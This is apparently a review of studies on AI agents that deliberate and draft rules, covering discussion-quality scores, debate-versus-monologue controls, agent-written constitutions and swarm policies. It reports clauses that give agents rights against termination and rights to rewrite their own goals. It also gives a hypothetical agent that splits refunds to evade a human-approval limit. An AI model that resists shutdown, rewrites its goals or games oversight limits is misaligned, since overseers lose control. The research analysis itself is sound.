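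Steenbergen and colleagues proposed using their index to test whether better discussion leads to better decisions, rather than assuming it does. That test requires a separate measure of the decision. A model judge could provide one by reading the draft, but it would need criteria for rules instead of speeches.

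## Does a high score show that AI agents reasoned together?

Discussions among AI agents can score about as well as human ones. A high score could mean that the agents took in one another's arguments, or only that each of them writes polite, well-reasoned text. Researchers have tried to tell these two possibilities apart by measuring whether the agents' views fit together better afterwards, and by rerunning discussions so that the agents can't see one another.

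### Human-level scores, smaller gains

Flechtner had groups of five agents discuss twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, including climate policy, healthcare and the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Each agent filled in a survey before and after two rounds of discussion. The agents ran on models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two of the eleven set-ups mixed models from different companies.

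The 1,980 runs covered eleven set-ups, twelve topics and three conditions, with five repeats of each combination. In the first condition (660 runs), the agents answered the survey twice without any discussion. In the second, they received only an instruction to deliberate. In the third, they also received instructions to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid agreeing too early. The table shows results from the third condition, except for the AQuA score, which covers both discussion conditions.

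| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' survey answers, before | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| The same distance, after | 6.8 | 17.6 |

The gap in AQuA scores is about a tenth of the standard deviation among the human contributions. It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). That doesn't prove the human and agent scores are equal, but a gap this small would hardly matter in practice. The comparison is also loose because the human scores come from Europolis, while the agents discussed the topics of twelve other assemblies.

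The agents gained about 30 percent as much as people did on the Deliberative Reason Index. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports p = 0.005 for the agents' gain, so it is unlikely to be due to chance on these twelve topics. But when Flechtner resampled the topics to estimate whether the gain would extend to others, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. The gain was about 0.24 for the Fremantle bridge and negative for Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents do better on concrete, local questions than on ethically contested ones. That is plausible, but no single topic's result is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

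The human gain is uncertain too, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.196. It is also a simple before-and-after change, whereas the agents' figure subtracts the change in runs without discussion. The agents also saw their earlier answers when they took the second survey, which may have discouraged them from changing any.

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, which introduces the simulation software DelibSim, reports the same experiment. Its abstract gives the same scores and the same number of runs, set-ups and topics. Flechtner also cites an earlier conference paper as the source of these data, so all three publications count as one body of evidence. The abstract of *Can LLMs deliberate?* calls all 1,980 runs deliberations, although a third of them had no discussion.

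The clearest difference between the agents and the people is that the agents were more alike at the start. Their survey answers were about a third as far apart as those of assembly members, and only about half as far apart even in groups that mixed models. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to disagree, they were usually developing different parts of a view they shared. In the retailer's case, one agent might add detail about fraud checks and another about records, without either questioning whether the policy covers what customers need.

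Flechtner also emphasizes that people's views moved closer together during deliberation while the agents' views moved slightly apart. This is weaker evidence of a difference between people and agents, because *Beyond Polarization* found that the views of people who deliberated in groups sometimes converged and sometimes diverged, depending on the issue.

### Giving the agents different views

The agents may have been alike only because they all had the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a pilot of 60 discussions across three topics and two models. For each topic, an algorithm sorted assembly members into five clusters by their survey answers. A language model then described each cluster's viewpoint, and another model had to work out from the description which considerations the cluster cared about most. Descriptions that failed this check were rewritten. Each discussion had one agent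 per viewpoint.

The average distance between agents' initial answers rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The gain on the Deliberative Reason Index fell by 0.058, which is within the range of chance. The agents' agreement rose by 0.066 on considerations but did not rise on policies. Among people discussing the same topics, agreement had risen by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies. Flechtner interprets the agents' pattern as a sign that they adjust their reasons to fit the policies they already favour.

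A simpler explanation is that an agent that kept its policy ranking may just have been following its prompt, which told it to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". The groups were also more divided than the assemblies they were based on. On energy policy, three of the five clusters contained only one or two people, but each cluster had an agent in every discussion. The pilot shows that adding disagreement doesn't automatically make a group's reasoning more coherent, but it doesn't establish how agents would behave if they were free to change their minds.

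### Agents that never hear one another

Jang and colleagues directly tested the effect of other participants. They put six agents with Korean personas in a group, three on each side of a policy question, such as whether to tackle environmental problems with tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds. Before the debate and after every round, each agent privately chose a side.

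These debates had the features of a good discussion. The agents answered one another more often as the rounds went on, and they nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 percent of the agents had changed sides by the end, and most groups went from an even split to a clear majority.

The researchers then ran the same agents in what they call a sealed monologue, in which each agent still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. Between 39 and 44 percent of the agents changed sides. On a question about housing support, an average of 5.70 of six agents running on GPT-6-sol favoured the same position after a debate, compared with 5.55 after monologues. For five of the six models, the 90 percent interval for the average difference between debate and monologue lay entirely within half an agent of zero. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash,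 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

Asking the same question again could also change some answers, so the researchers repeated the survey without letting the agents speak. With GPT-6-sol, 16 percent of answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split. So the agents moved towards a majority when they wrote out arguments, either alone or in a group.

The most likely cause is that the agents share a leaning because they run on the same model. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol groups ended with much the same positions whether they started evenly split, all on one side or all on the other. In some groups, a majority ended up supporting a position that no member had held at the start.

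This control shows that a shift towards agreement is not, by itself, evidence that agents persuaded one another. In the live debates, the agents may still have responded to one another's arguments, even if each would have come up with those arguments alone.

Averages can also hide the influence of other participants. If participants push one group towards penalties and another towards voluntary efforts, the average can stay the same. Jang and colleagues therefore compared debate and monologue group by group, and subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue. With GPT-6-sol, debate shifted the final count by 0.32 agents per group beyond that difference. The shift was 1.20 agents on the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas had been closely divided in the initial survey. Other participants seem to matter most where the model has no strong leaning.

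Another experiment suggests that agents give less weight to an argument when it comes from a peer. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from survey records of a 2017 South Korean panel that considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They gave each agent an argument against its own position and varied only how the argument's source was labeled. The table shows how many GPT-6-sol agents switched sides.

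| Label on the argument | Agents that switched sides |
|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 92.6% |
| No source | 74.5% |
| An expert who has studied the issue | 33.5% |
| Another participant in the group | 18.1% |

In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. In a drafting group, if only the clerk's agent points out that the refund policy needs an appeal route, the others may discount the point because it came from another participant. But the experiment tested arguments for and against a fixed choice, and agents might respond differently to a practical point about a missing clause.

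### Rooms where nobody changes position

Jang and colleagues also added one line to the first-round prompt that told each agent which side it supported, or had the agent open by arguing for that side. Fewer agents then changed sides in every model, and with GPT-6-sol almost none did. The agents' own earlier statements kept them from switching. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns from it before asking for its choice, 47 percent changed sides, but hiding the turns of a peer on the same side had no effect.

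The researchers compared scores for a sample of these "frozen" rooms, in which no agent changed sides, with scores for live debates. They separately compared the sealed monologues with a larger sample of live debates. Each number below is the average of two model judges' scores.

| Measure | Live debates | Sealed monologues | Live debates, smaller sample | Frozen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
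| Common good (0–2) | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | – | – | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The monologues scored slightly higher than the debates on all three measures that apply to monologues. The frozen rooms scored higher than the live debates on every measure except appeals to the common good, and much higher on respect. This may be because agents who still face opponents in the last round have more counterarguments to acknowledge.

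High scores for monologues and frozen rooms show different limits of the scoring. A monologue involves no exchange, so its high scores show that judges can reward an agent's justification even when nobody has heard it. Agents in a frozen room do read one another's arguments, and keeping a position after hearing the objections can be reasonable. Their high scores show only that a score can't be used to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

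Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found a similar gap between what agents write and what they choose. Committees of two or three agents debated 50 opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile on each turn. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 percent of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile. Yet they chose the same option in their initial and final answers in 92 to 97 percent of cases.

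Far fewer agents changed their answers in Qian's debates than in the live debates run by Jang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Qian's agents could see everyone's initial answers, including their own, throughout the debate. This resembles the reminder that kept the Korean personas from changing their answers.

Qian also found that some agents register objections without changing their conclusion, which a simple choice of sides would not show. After a peer pushed back, agents running on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from agreeing completely with their earlier statement to agreeing with most of it in 46 of 55 cases, while keeping the same answer. Agents running on another model, Inkling, rarely changed how much they agreed.

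Justification may be a better sign of influence in human discussion than in discussion among AI agents. *Beyond Polarization* linked 6,232 statements by 617 people to surveys of their opinions. The support people voiced in discussion predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, and the link was stronger when they justified their statements well. This is a correlation, but it suggests why researchers might trust a justification score for people. The sealed monologues show that the same score needs separate evidence when the speakers are AI agents.

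### When better discussion goes with better answers

The strongest evidence that process quality matters for AI agents comes from questions with a known answer. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, did not score speeches for politeness or justification alone. They tracked how agents' positions changed from round to round, using four metrics:

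- Engagement is how much agents change their positions, weighted by how well they justify each change. On a five-point scale, a move of two points with reasoning rated 0.8 counts as 1.6, while the same move with reasoning rated 0.1 counts as 0.2.
- Responsiveness is how often a justified change brings an agent closer to the rest of the group.
- Influence asymmetry is how far changes of position follow a single agent. A low value is better.
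- Balance is high when a group converges gradually, and low when it agrees all at once or swings back and forth.

A model judge rates the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. The researchers checked the metrics by deliberately making some debates worse. Engagement fell by 81 percent when they told agents never to change position, and the score for evenly spread influence fell by 83 percent when they had one agent dominate.

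Groups of agents then answered 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from academic and professional fields. They debated for up to five rounds in complementary roles, such as sceptic, evidence reader and verifier. Some evidence readers could look things up. The table shows how strongly different signals correlated with a correct final answer, across three models and a mixed group.

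| Signal | Correlation with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Length of the debate in tokens | 0.10–0.13 |
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 0.17–0.20 |
| Score from a model judge | 0.35–0.39 |
| Average of the four process metrics | 0.52–0.57 |

The difference was largest when most of the agents started with a wrong answer. In these cases, debates with high process scores reached the correct answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for debates with low scores.

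Part of this result follows from how the metrics work. A group that starts with a wrong majority usually has to change some answers to end up right, and changing answers raises both the engagement and responsiveness scores. These scores also rise when an agent gives up a correct answer to join a wrong majority, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the group recovered. But the metrics also include a model judge's rating of the reasoning, and the judge may rate reasoning higher when it leads to the right answer. Of the 100 questions, only those where the majority started out wrong count toward the recovery rates.

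Accuracy rose as the metrics went from low to moderate, but it levelled off or fell at the highest values of several metrics. Agents that change their answers too readily can abandon a correct one. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

Pitre and colleagues also ran debates about city planning and politics, where no answer key exists, and asked human annotators which of two transcripts showed better deliberation. The average of the process metrics matched their choice 70 to 75 percent of the time, and a model judge matched it 56 to 63 percent of the time. This supports using the metrics to measure how good a discussion is, but not how good the decisions are, because the annotators were told to ignore whether they agreed with the final position.

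All of these comparisons are between one debate and another. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included a control much like the sealed monologue, but for questions with known answers. Teams of ten identical agents worked on hard mathematics and science problems. In some runs, agents read one another's reasoning before revising their answers. In others, each agent revised its answer alone. Revising alone was at least as accurate as debating, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Debating agents often switched to the most common answer, even when a teammate had the right one.

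Better debates can go with better answers even if debating is no better on average than working alone. The setup also favoured debate in only one of the studies. Bertalanič and Fortuna used small models without roles, so their agents had little to offer one another. Pitre and colleagues gave their agents different jobs and sometimes different information, like the members of a hidden-profile group.

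### Why the findings differ

The results conflict only if "process quality" means the same thing in every study.

| Study | What it measured in the discussion | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flechtner | Features of each contribution, such as justification and respect | Topics from citizens' assemblies | How well views on considerations and policies fit together |
| Jang and colleagues | Justification, common good, respect and reciprocity | Choices between two policies | Which side agents chose, with and without peers |
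| Qian | Agreement that agents reported and expressed | Opinion questions | Whether agents kept their initial answer |
| Pitre and colleagues | Changes of position and who they followed | Multiple-choice questions | Whether the final answer was correct |

The Discourse Quality Index rates a frozen room highly because the debate scores well on justification and respect. The method of Pitre and colleagues would flag the same debate, giving it an engagement score of zero because nobody changes sides.

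The scores would not reliably reveal that an agent had reasoned without hearing the others. If six agents start evenly split and one switches, it joins three supporters and leaves two allies. Responsiveness counts that as a move towards the group, even if the agent never heard the others. Only a rerun without the other participants can show whether they made a difference.

These studies measured survey answers, choices between positions and multiple-choice answers. None graded a finished policy document, so they can't establish whether a well-scored discussion leads to a policy with better coverage or more workable rules. The positive result from Pitre and colleagues is especially hard to apply to policy drafting, because their agents only had to recognise the correct answer in a list, while drafters have to think of the provisions themselves.

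## What do rule sets written by AI agents leave out?

In two experiments from 2026, groups of AI agents wrote rules. Ricaud and Galushko collected 40 constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. Anthis and colleagues collected 1,000 short policies on AI swarms, which are groups of agents that coordinate on tasks with little human direction. The drafts covered the obvious subjects, and most participants approved of them, but many of the constitutions granted a right without giving anyone the job of enforcing it.

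### What the 40 constitutions share

Ricaud and Galushko ran their five-phase procedure in April 2026 with six models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, Elephant Alpha, GLM-4.5-Air, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. Elephant Alpha and GLM-4.5-Air had four sessions each, and the others had eight each. The brief described a virtual world that was open to humans in half of the sessions and closed to them in the rest. The 40 drafts contain 627 clauses, or about 16 each.

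The researchers sorted the clauses into 11 themes and 50 narrower topics, with help from Claude models. The sorting is approximate. Two of the researchers independently sorted 100 clauses by theme and agreed on 64 of them (kappa = 0.60).

Eight provisions appear in most or all of the draft constitutions. Every draft bans "digital slavery", meaning the subjugation of an agent's mind. The drafts also commonly protect agents from arbitrary termination and from tampering with their identity, guarantee them minimum computing power, and give vulnerable agents special protection. Due process, irreversible environmental harm, and deceptive or deliberately opaque designs each come up in about 88 percent of sessions.

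Beyond these provisions, the content of the rules varied widely by model. Half of GLM-4.5-Air's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. A rule set drafted by a single model would therefore reflect that model's emphasis.

Nearly every draft constitution would count as complete if the four headings in its brief were the list of required rules. For example, freedom from arbitrary termination is a negative right, guaranteed computing power is a positive right, and the ban on digital slavery is a red line.

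The debaters also objected to few clauses. The Pragmatist and the Communitarian each voted against 1.9 percent of them, and the Libertarian against 14.9 percent. Even the authoritarian Hegemon opposed only about a quarter, partly because it voted for every clause when run on two of the models.

### Due process with nobody to provide it

Agents wrote about ending an agent more than about any other act, in 86 clauses across 38 of the 40 constitutions. Human law already has a procedure for such cases, in which a tribunal establishes the facts, applies a standard of proof, allows an appeal and can order a remedy. Ricaud and Galushko checked how much of this procedure the agents had borrowed.

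| What the clause contains | Clauses, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| Who may end an agent | 18 |
| A demand for due process or adjudication, but no adjudicator | 27 |
| Any concrete step in a procedure | 17 |
| No test for a lawful termination beyond the word "arbitrary" | About two-fifths |

Remedies such as reinstatement or compensation appear in only 10 sessions.

Ricaud and Galushko describe a failure they call "hollowing," in which a draft uses the language of a legal doctrine but leaves out the institution that makes it work. For example, one clause requires "a transparent judicial process" without naming anyone to run it. An agent facing termination could cite that clause but wouldn't know where to take its case.

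These figures may overstate the problem because they count clauses one at a time. Constitutions often guarantee due process in one place and create courts in another. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution guarantees due process without naming a court because Article III already provides for the courts. Some of the 27 clauses could likewise rely on a body that another clause creates. Of the 38 constitutions that deal with termination, 24 have no termination clause that specifies who may end an agent. Finding out how many of those 24 have no decision-maker at all would require reading each constitution as a whole for a body with the power to hear the case.

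The required length could also explain some of the gaps. The Secretary's instruction to compress allowed only 6 to 20 points in total, and Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that their procedure may have left little room for adjudicators, standards of proof and remedies.

But the drafts had room to say who decides on termination. Those that deal with the subject have an average of 2.3 clauses on it, and one sentence is enough to assign the decision. A clause on vulnerable agents, for example, creates an elected ombudsman who receives complaints, carries out regular assessments and "may issue temporary injunctions to protect at-risk agents". The researchers also found recognisable procedures, tests and remedies in the clauses on audits, privacy and disclosure. The models could write working procedures within the same limits, but usually didn't when the subject was termination.

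### New powers treated as familiar ones

Human constitutions have no rules for citizens who can edit their own minds. The agents wrote 49 clauses on such self-modification. Of these, 41 grant it as a right, four restrict it, and none bans it outright. One of the four restrictions prohibits self-modifying code that "removes built-in ethical constraints".

Ricaud and Galushko use "misfiling" for cases where drafters lack a category for something new and put it under the nearest familiar one. They think the agents misfiled self-modification as a form of learning. One constitution written by the Mistral model gives agents a right to "autonomously evolve their goals, values, and capabilities". That right would cover a refund agent that learns to spot fraud better after handling a thousand claims. It would also cover a very different change, in which the agent replaces its goal of paying valid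 claims with a goal of paying as little as possible.

Ten clauses mention learning and changes to code or architecture in the same sentence, and no constitution distinguishes adapting to experience from rewriting one's own goals. The agents could set such limits elsewhere. One clause on self-replication lets an agent use at most 2 percent of its computing power per day to copy itself. Anything beyond routine maintenance needs prior approval from a quorum of at least 70 percent of the agents designated as "resource-stewards".

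The researchers offer the confusion with learning as a plausible explanation. Another possibility is that the brief was for an "AI Bill of Rights", which would encourage any drafter to turn a new subject into a right.

The rules on consent have a less obvious problem, which Ricaud and Galushko call "non-registration". Drafters apply a doctrine to a case that breaks one of its assumptions, and nobody notices. These rules appear in 35 of the 40 sessions, and most follow human models such as consent to medical treatment. Those models assume that the patient who wakes up after an operation is the person who agreed to it.

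The assumption that whoever consents remains the same afterwards may fail for software. Suppose an agent agrees to be restored to last month's version of itself. The restored version won't remember agreeing and might object. If someone makes two copies of an agent, each copy might claim the right to withdraw the original's consent. An Elephant Alpha constitution lets agents "pause, audit, and roll back any state transition" while preserving "a verifiable chain of cognitive continuity". The clause depends on the agent remaining the same throughout, which is what the parties to a dispute would be arguing about. None of the 627 clauses addresses whether consent given before a rollback, a split or a rewrite binds the agent that exists afterwards.

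To measure how far the drafts departed from human law, the researchers turned each clause into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then calculated its distance from the most similar passages in 187 national constitutions and three human-rights charters, and separately from those in five digital-rights documents. Of the four topics they studied closely, self-modification was the furthest from human constitutions and so most needed new ideas, but the agents were least inventive there, writing clauses that varied little. Inspection rights were much closer to existing law and produced a wider range of provisions.

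A lack of precedent can't explain all of the gaps. Human law has plenty of precedent on termination, yet the agents' termination clauses were vague and similar to one another.

Ricaud and Galushko connect their findings to Zahavy's argument that language models can apply existing premises but can't come up with new ones. Their experiment is weak evidence for a permanent limit of this kind, because the models included a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and nobody gave the same brief to stronger models or to human lawyers. The experiment does show that these models, given this brief and procedure, did not work out what the new situations required.

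### Which gaps are real omissions?

A missing provision is a failure only if the document needs it. The brief for the constitutions requires them to set out the rights and obligations of AI agents, not of humans, and does not mention courts, self-modification or consent. None of the gaps breaches the brief, so the missing provisions are needed only if the situation or the draft itself requires them.

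The clearest omission is someone to adjudicate. A constitution that promises due process before termination needs somebody to provide it, even if the brief didn't ask for that. A newly founded nation has no courts, so the promise can't be carried out unless another clause provides for a decision-maker.

There is also a good case for limiting self-modification. The brief required red lines that no agent may cross. If an agent respects a red line because of its values, and the constitution lets it change those values freely, it can remove its own reason for respecting the line. The red line would still forbid the act, but it would depend entirely on enforcement. A constitution that includes both red lines and the freedom to self-modify needs a rule on how they fit together.

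The gap on consent matters in fewer drafts. Only 13 clauses, from 11 sessions, cover restoring an agent to an earlier state, although other clauses require consent before anyone merges an agent, splits it or rewrites its values. Human courts often settle such questions as cases arise, so a constitution could reasonably leave them open if it created a body to decide them.

Provisions on humans appear in 13 of the 40 drafts. Their absence from the rest is less clearly an omission, because half of the sessions concerned a world that humans could not enter. Humans are mentioned in 9 of the 20 drafts for the world open to them and in 4 of the 20 for the closed one. Gemini wrote 18 of the 33 relevant clauses, and Mistral wrote 9.

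That leaves 11 constitutions with no provision about human visitors, although their world has them. The brief described humans as visitors to a world that belonged to the agents, and it listed other subjects that the drafters had to cover. A careful drafter might still have asked what visitors may do and who answers for harm to them. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants human accountability in the result must write it into the brief. On that view, the people who wrote the brief are as responsible for the omission as the agents are.

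### A thousand policies that finished early

Anthis and colleagues gave their agents a shorter task. Five agents, each representing a simulated person, discussed how to govern AI swarms, and the Policy Writer turned their views into three to ten one-sentence rules. The brief's suggested topics were who may join a swarm, how members must treat one another, the penalties for misbehaviour, and when members may act in the real world. Half of the sessions also specified one of five jobs for the swarm, such as running customer service for an online retailer, including refunds.

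A Gemini model then checked the 1,000 final policies for several kinds of rule. It found that 916 required humans to approve some type of action. Only 35 protected an agent from punishment for reporting a problem, and 10 penalized sabotage of the shared workspace or deliberately false reports. The paper doesn't say whether humans checked these labels.

For the retailer, such a policy might require a human to approve any refund above $50. Suppose one agent notices another splitting large refunds into small ones to stay under the limit. Nearly all of the 1,000 policies have no rule to protect an agent that reports this, and no specific penalty for an agent that makes up such an accusation.

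Still, these gaps are weak evidence of failure. The brief required neither rule, and a group limited to ten sentences has to leave things out. The count of 10 covers a narrow category, so other policies may penalise other kinds of misconduct. In half of the sessions, the agents were told that the swarm had a tool for reporting problems to human operators, so protection for reporting is more relevant there. Even if all 35 protective rules came from those sessions, only 7 percent of those sessions would have one. But an operator could reasonably put that protection in a separate document.

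The figure of 916, by contrast, may make the policies look better than they are. The Policy Writer's instructions called for one sentence on "what must or must not be done, and by whom", with no explanation beneath it. They did not require the policy to state who decides doubtful cases or what happens after a breach. A rule such as "Agents must obtain human approval before any high-stakes action" would fit the format and count towards the 916, but an agent following it would still need to know which human to ask and which actions are high-stakes.

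All 1,000 discussions ended after the fifth round, the earliest the rules allowed. They could have run for up to twenty rounds, but the Policy Writer had to end a discussion once another round would not change the policy. Anthis and colleagues attribute the early endings to the agents having already agreed.

The simulated people gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and in 90 percent of cases they found the rule they most wanted in it. But they also gave an average of 3.97 to policies from groups in which they had no representative, and found their favourite rule in 69 percent of those. Much of their satisfaction therefore seems to come from wanting similar things to one another, and less from what happened in a particular discussion.

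The Policy Writer alone decided when to stop, and it may tend to stop as soon as it can. The discussions may therefore have ended early for reasons other than agreement alone. Requiring at least eight rounds could test this. If all those discussions ended at round eight, the timing would be poor evidence of when the agents ran out of objections.

The stopping rule depended on whether the policy would change, not on whether it was complete. The instructions allowed representatives to express satisfaction later in the discussion if the draft had moved towards their priorities. Nobody was assigned to look for a rule that all five representatives had overlooked. The Policy Writer also had to make real changes in its final message, so a final policy could contain wording that no representative had seen.

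Anthis and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so in their later experiments they replaced the open-ended task with dividing a budget among four priorities, which gave the agents something to argue about. Because the researchers supplied the priorities, these experiments could not be used to study what agents leave out.

### Counting votes and grading clauses

Other research on AI lawmaking has focused on how agents persuade one another. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave groups of agents four legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. An agent earned ten points if its proposal won and five if it tied.

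The researchers measured how often agents won, voted for themselves, returned favours and switched alliances. In groups of ten different models, DeepSeek-R1 won the most rounds, 21 of 120, while 30 rounds had no winner. The researchers also had language models label the main theme of each rule and justification. Fairness was the most common theme, at roughly 40 to 60 percent of the texts in mixed groups.

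None of this shows whether a rule would work. A proposal that appeals to fairness can win votes without naming anyone to enforce it, even over a complete rule. The themes don't show whether a rule is complete either, since one labelled "accountability" may still not specify who is accountable. Hota and Jokinen leave expert evaluation of the rules to future work. They also excluded rounds in which agents produced malformed or inconsistent rules, which makes sense in a study of voting but removes the cases that would matter most in a study of unusable rules.

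Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, come closer to grading rules against a list of requirements, although their models did not deliberate. They had four small models write about 8,900 individual contract clauses on 22 subjects, from confidentiality to termination. Three model judges then scored each clause on nine dimensions, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void, illegal or the cause of litigation). One dimension, completeness, covers whether the clause has the exceptions, notice requirements, remedies and procedural details it needs.

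The clause's final grade is its worst score on any dimension:

R(x) = max s_d(x),

where x is the clause and s_d(x) is its score on dimension d. Suppose a clause scores 1 on eight dimensions and 4 on completeness. Its average would be an excellent 1.3, but its grade is 4. This method suits rules better than an average does, because clear wording doesn't make up for a missing remedy.

By this standard, the judges rated 24 percent of the clauses ready to use, 17 percent generally safe, 36 percent ambiguous or risky, and 23 percent problematic or potentially unenforceable. Only seven clauses received the worst grade. Results varied widely by model. The judges rated 43 percent of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses ready to use, compared with 9 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. The Gemini clauses were fluent but often left the legal position unclear.

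Some of the defects closely resemble hollowing. Narayanan and Singh cite a clause requiring "commercially reasonable safeguards to protect customer information". It sounds protective but can omit any measurable standard of security, any duty to notify customers of a breach and any procedure for responding to one. A single model wrote each clause, so group discussion can't have caused these gaps. The model also had a whole clause for one subject, so the pressure to fit a constitution into 20 points can't explain them either.

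The percentages call for some caution. The researchers designed their prompts to provoke 34 kinds of failure, so ordinary requests might produce fewer defects. People reviewed only about a tenth of the results, and one of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the drafters. This apparently didn't tilt the grades much in its favor, since it had the highest share of clauses in the two worst grades.

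Contract lawyers know from long experience which exceptions a limit on liability should contain, so Narayanan and Singh could tell their judges what to look for. Ricaud and Galushko had no such list for a nation of AI agents, and Anthis and colleagues did not set one for swarms. The counts from these last two groups show how often provisions appear, but calculating a coverage score would require first deciding which provisions the documents needed.

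## Do the agents' rules work when they are put into force?

Reading a draft can show that nobody has the job of enforcing it, but not whether agents would follow it anyway. Niranjani and colleagues tested this in 180 simulated games. Six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, played with no rules, rules they had voted for, or rules a computer search had found beforehand.

### Three games and two ways of making rules

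In the grid world, agents gather wood, stone and gems on a six-by-six board and deliver them to their team's building project. They can also attack or rob one another. In the public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. In the trading market, each agent holds some goods, privately wants others and proposes swaps. In all three games, an "overseer" removes the worst-performing agent every ten turns.

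Because the voting groups made their rules without any discussion, their results are evidence about self-made rules, not about deliberation.

The search, like the voting groups, started from a blank constitution. A language model rewrote the rules, a program ran a game under the new version and scored it, and the model rewrote promising versions further. After 30 rounds, the researchers imposed the best constitution, unchanged, from the first turn of each test game.

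The table shows average stability scores, which reward productivity and survival and subtract harm. Each average covers ten games.

| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The searched rules clearly beat the voted ones in the first two games. Voted rules were better than none in the public goods game (p = 0.004). In the grid world, their advantage over having no rules could be due to chance (p = 0.18), since individual voting groups scored anywhere from 0.115 to 0.433. In the trading market, no difference was significant. The researchers argue that a general rule can't help much there because a good trade depends on what two particular agents privately want.

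The search had advantages over the voters. It could try many constitutions and discard the bad ones, while each voting group had a single game. Its instructions also included the scoring formula, which the instructions for proposing and voting did not mention.

### What a free-rider gains

The public goods game shows most clearly what a rule has to achieve. If all six players contribute their ten tokens, the game multiplies the pool of 60 by 1.5 and divides the resulting 90 equally, so each player gets 15. If one player keeps their ten tokens, the pool of 50 grows to only 75, and each player gets 12.5. The free-rider then has 22.5 tokens, 7.5 more than they would have by contributing, while the group's total falls from 90 to 85.

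Players may also pay to punish. Each token spent on punishment takes three from its target.

| Situation | Free-rider's earnings | Other players' earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | – | 15 |
| One player keeps ten tokens | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Three others also spend one token each on punishment | 13.5 | 11.5 for those three, 12.5 for the other two |

Three punishment tokens take 9 from the free-rider, more than the 7.5 gained by free-riding, so a player who expects that punishment does better by contributing. But the punishers end up with less than the two players who left the punishing to them. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on a similar game, calls this a second-order dilemma, in which enforcement can increase cooperation but reduces the enforcer's payoff.

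The constitution found by search for this game has three rules for agents: (1) contribute ten tokens every round, (2) spend one token (never more than one a round) to punish a player who contributed less in the previous round, and (3) announce "I will contribute 10". Agents can carry out each rule with an action the game provides.

The best-scoring voted constitution, by contrast, requires players to contribute between 1 and 10 percent of their wealth, with amounts outside that range "automatically adjusted". It also sets up a redistribution pool for the poorest players and an emergency relief fund. But the game had no mechanism to adjust a contribution, fill the pool or pay out relief. Agents read the rules and decided whether to comply. In the grid world, one group assigned the overseer to track exemptions and apply reduced penalties, but the overseer could only remove agents.

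Many of the 40 constitutions promised due process when there was no one to judge cases, and these groups voted for penalties that no one was there to collect. The retailer's agents could make the same mistake by writing that "the system blocks any refund above the limit" when nobody has built such a block.

### When contributing loses money

Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier. At 0.75, if all six players contribute their 10 tokens, the 60 tokens become 45 and each player gets back 7.5. The group would do best by contributing nothing, but the rules found by search at a multiplier of 1.5 still required agents to contribute everything.

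| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The searched rules fell from best to worst, although their score barely changed, because the researchers measure wealth relative to what full contribution would earn, which falls with the multiplier. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the voted rules adapted, since the agents who wrote them could see the multiplier in their game.

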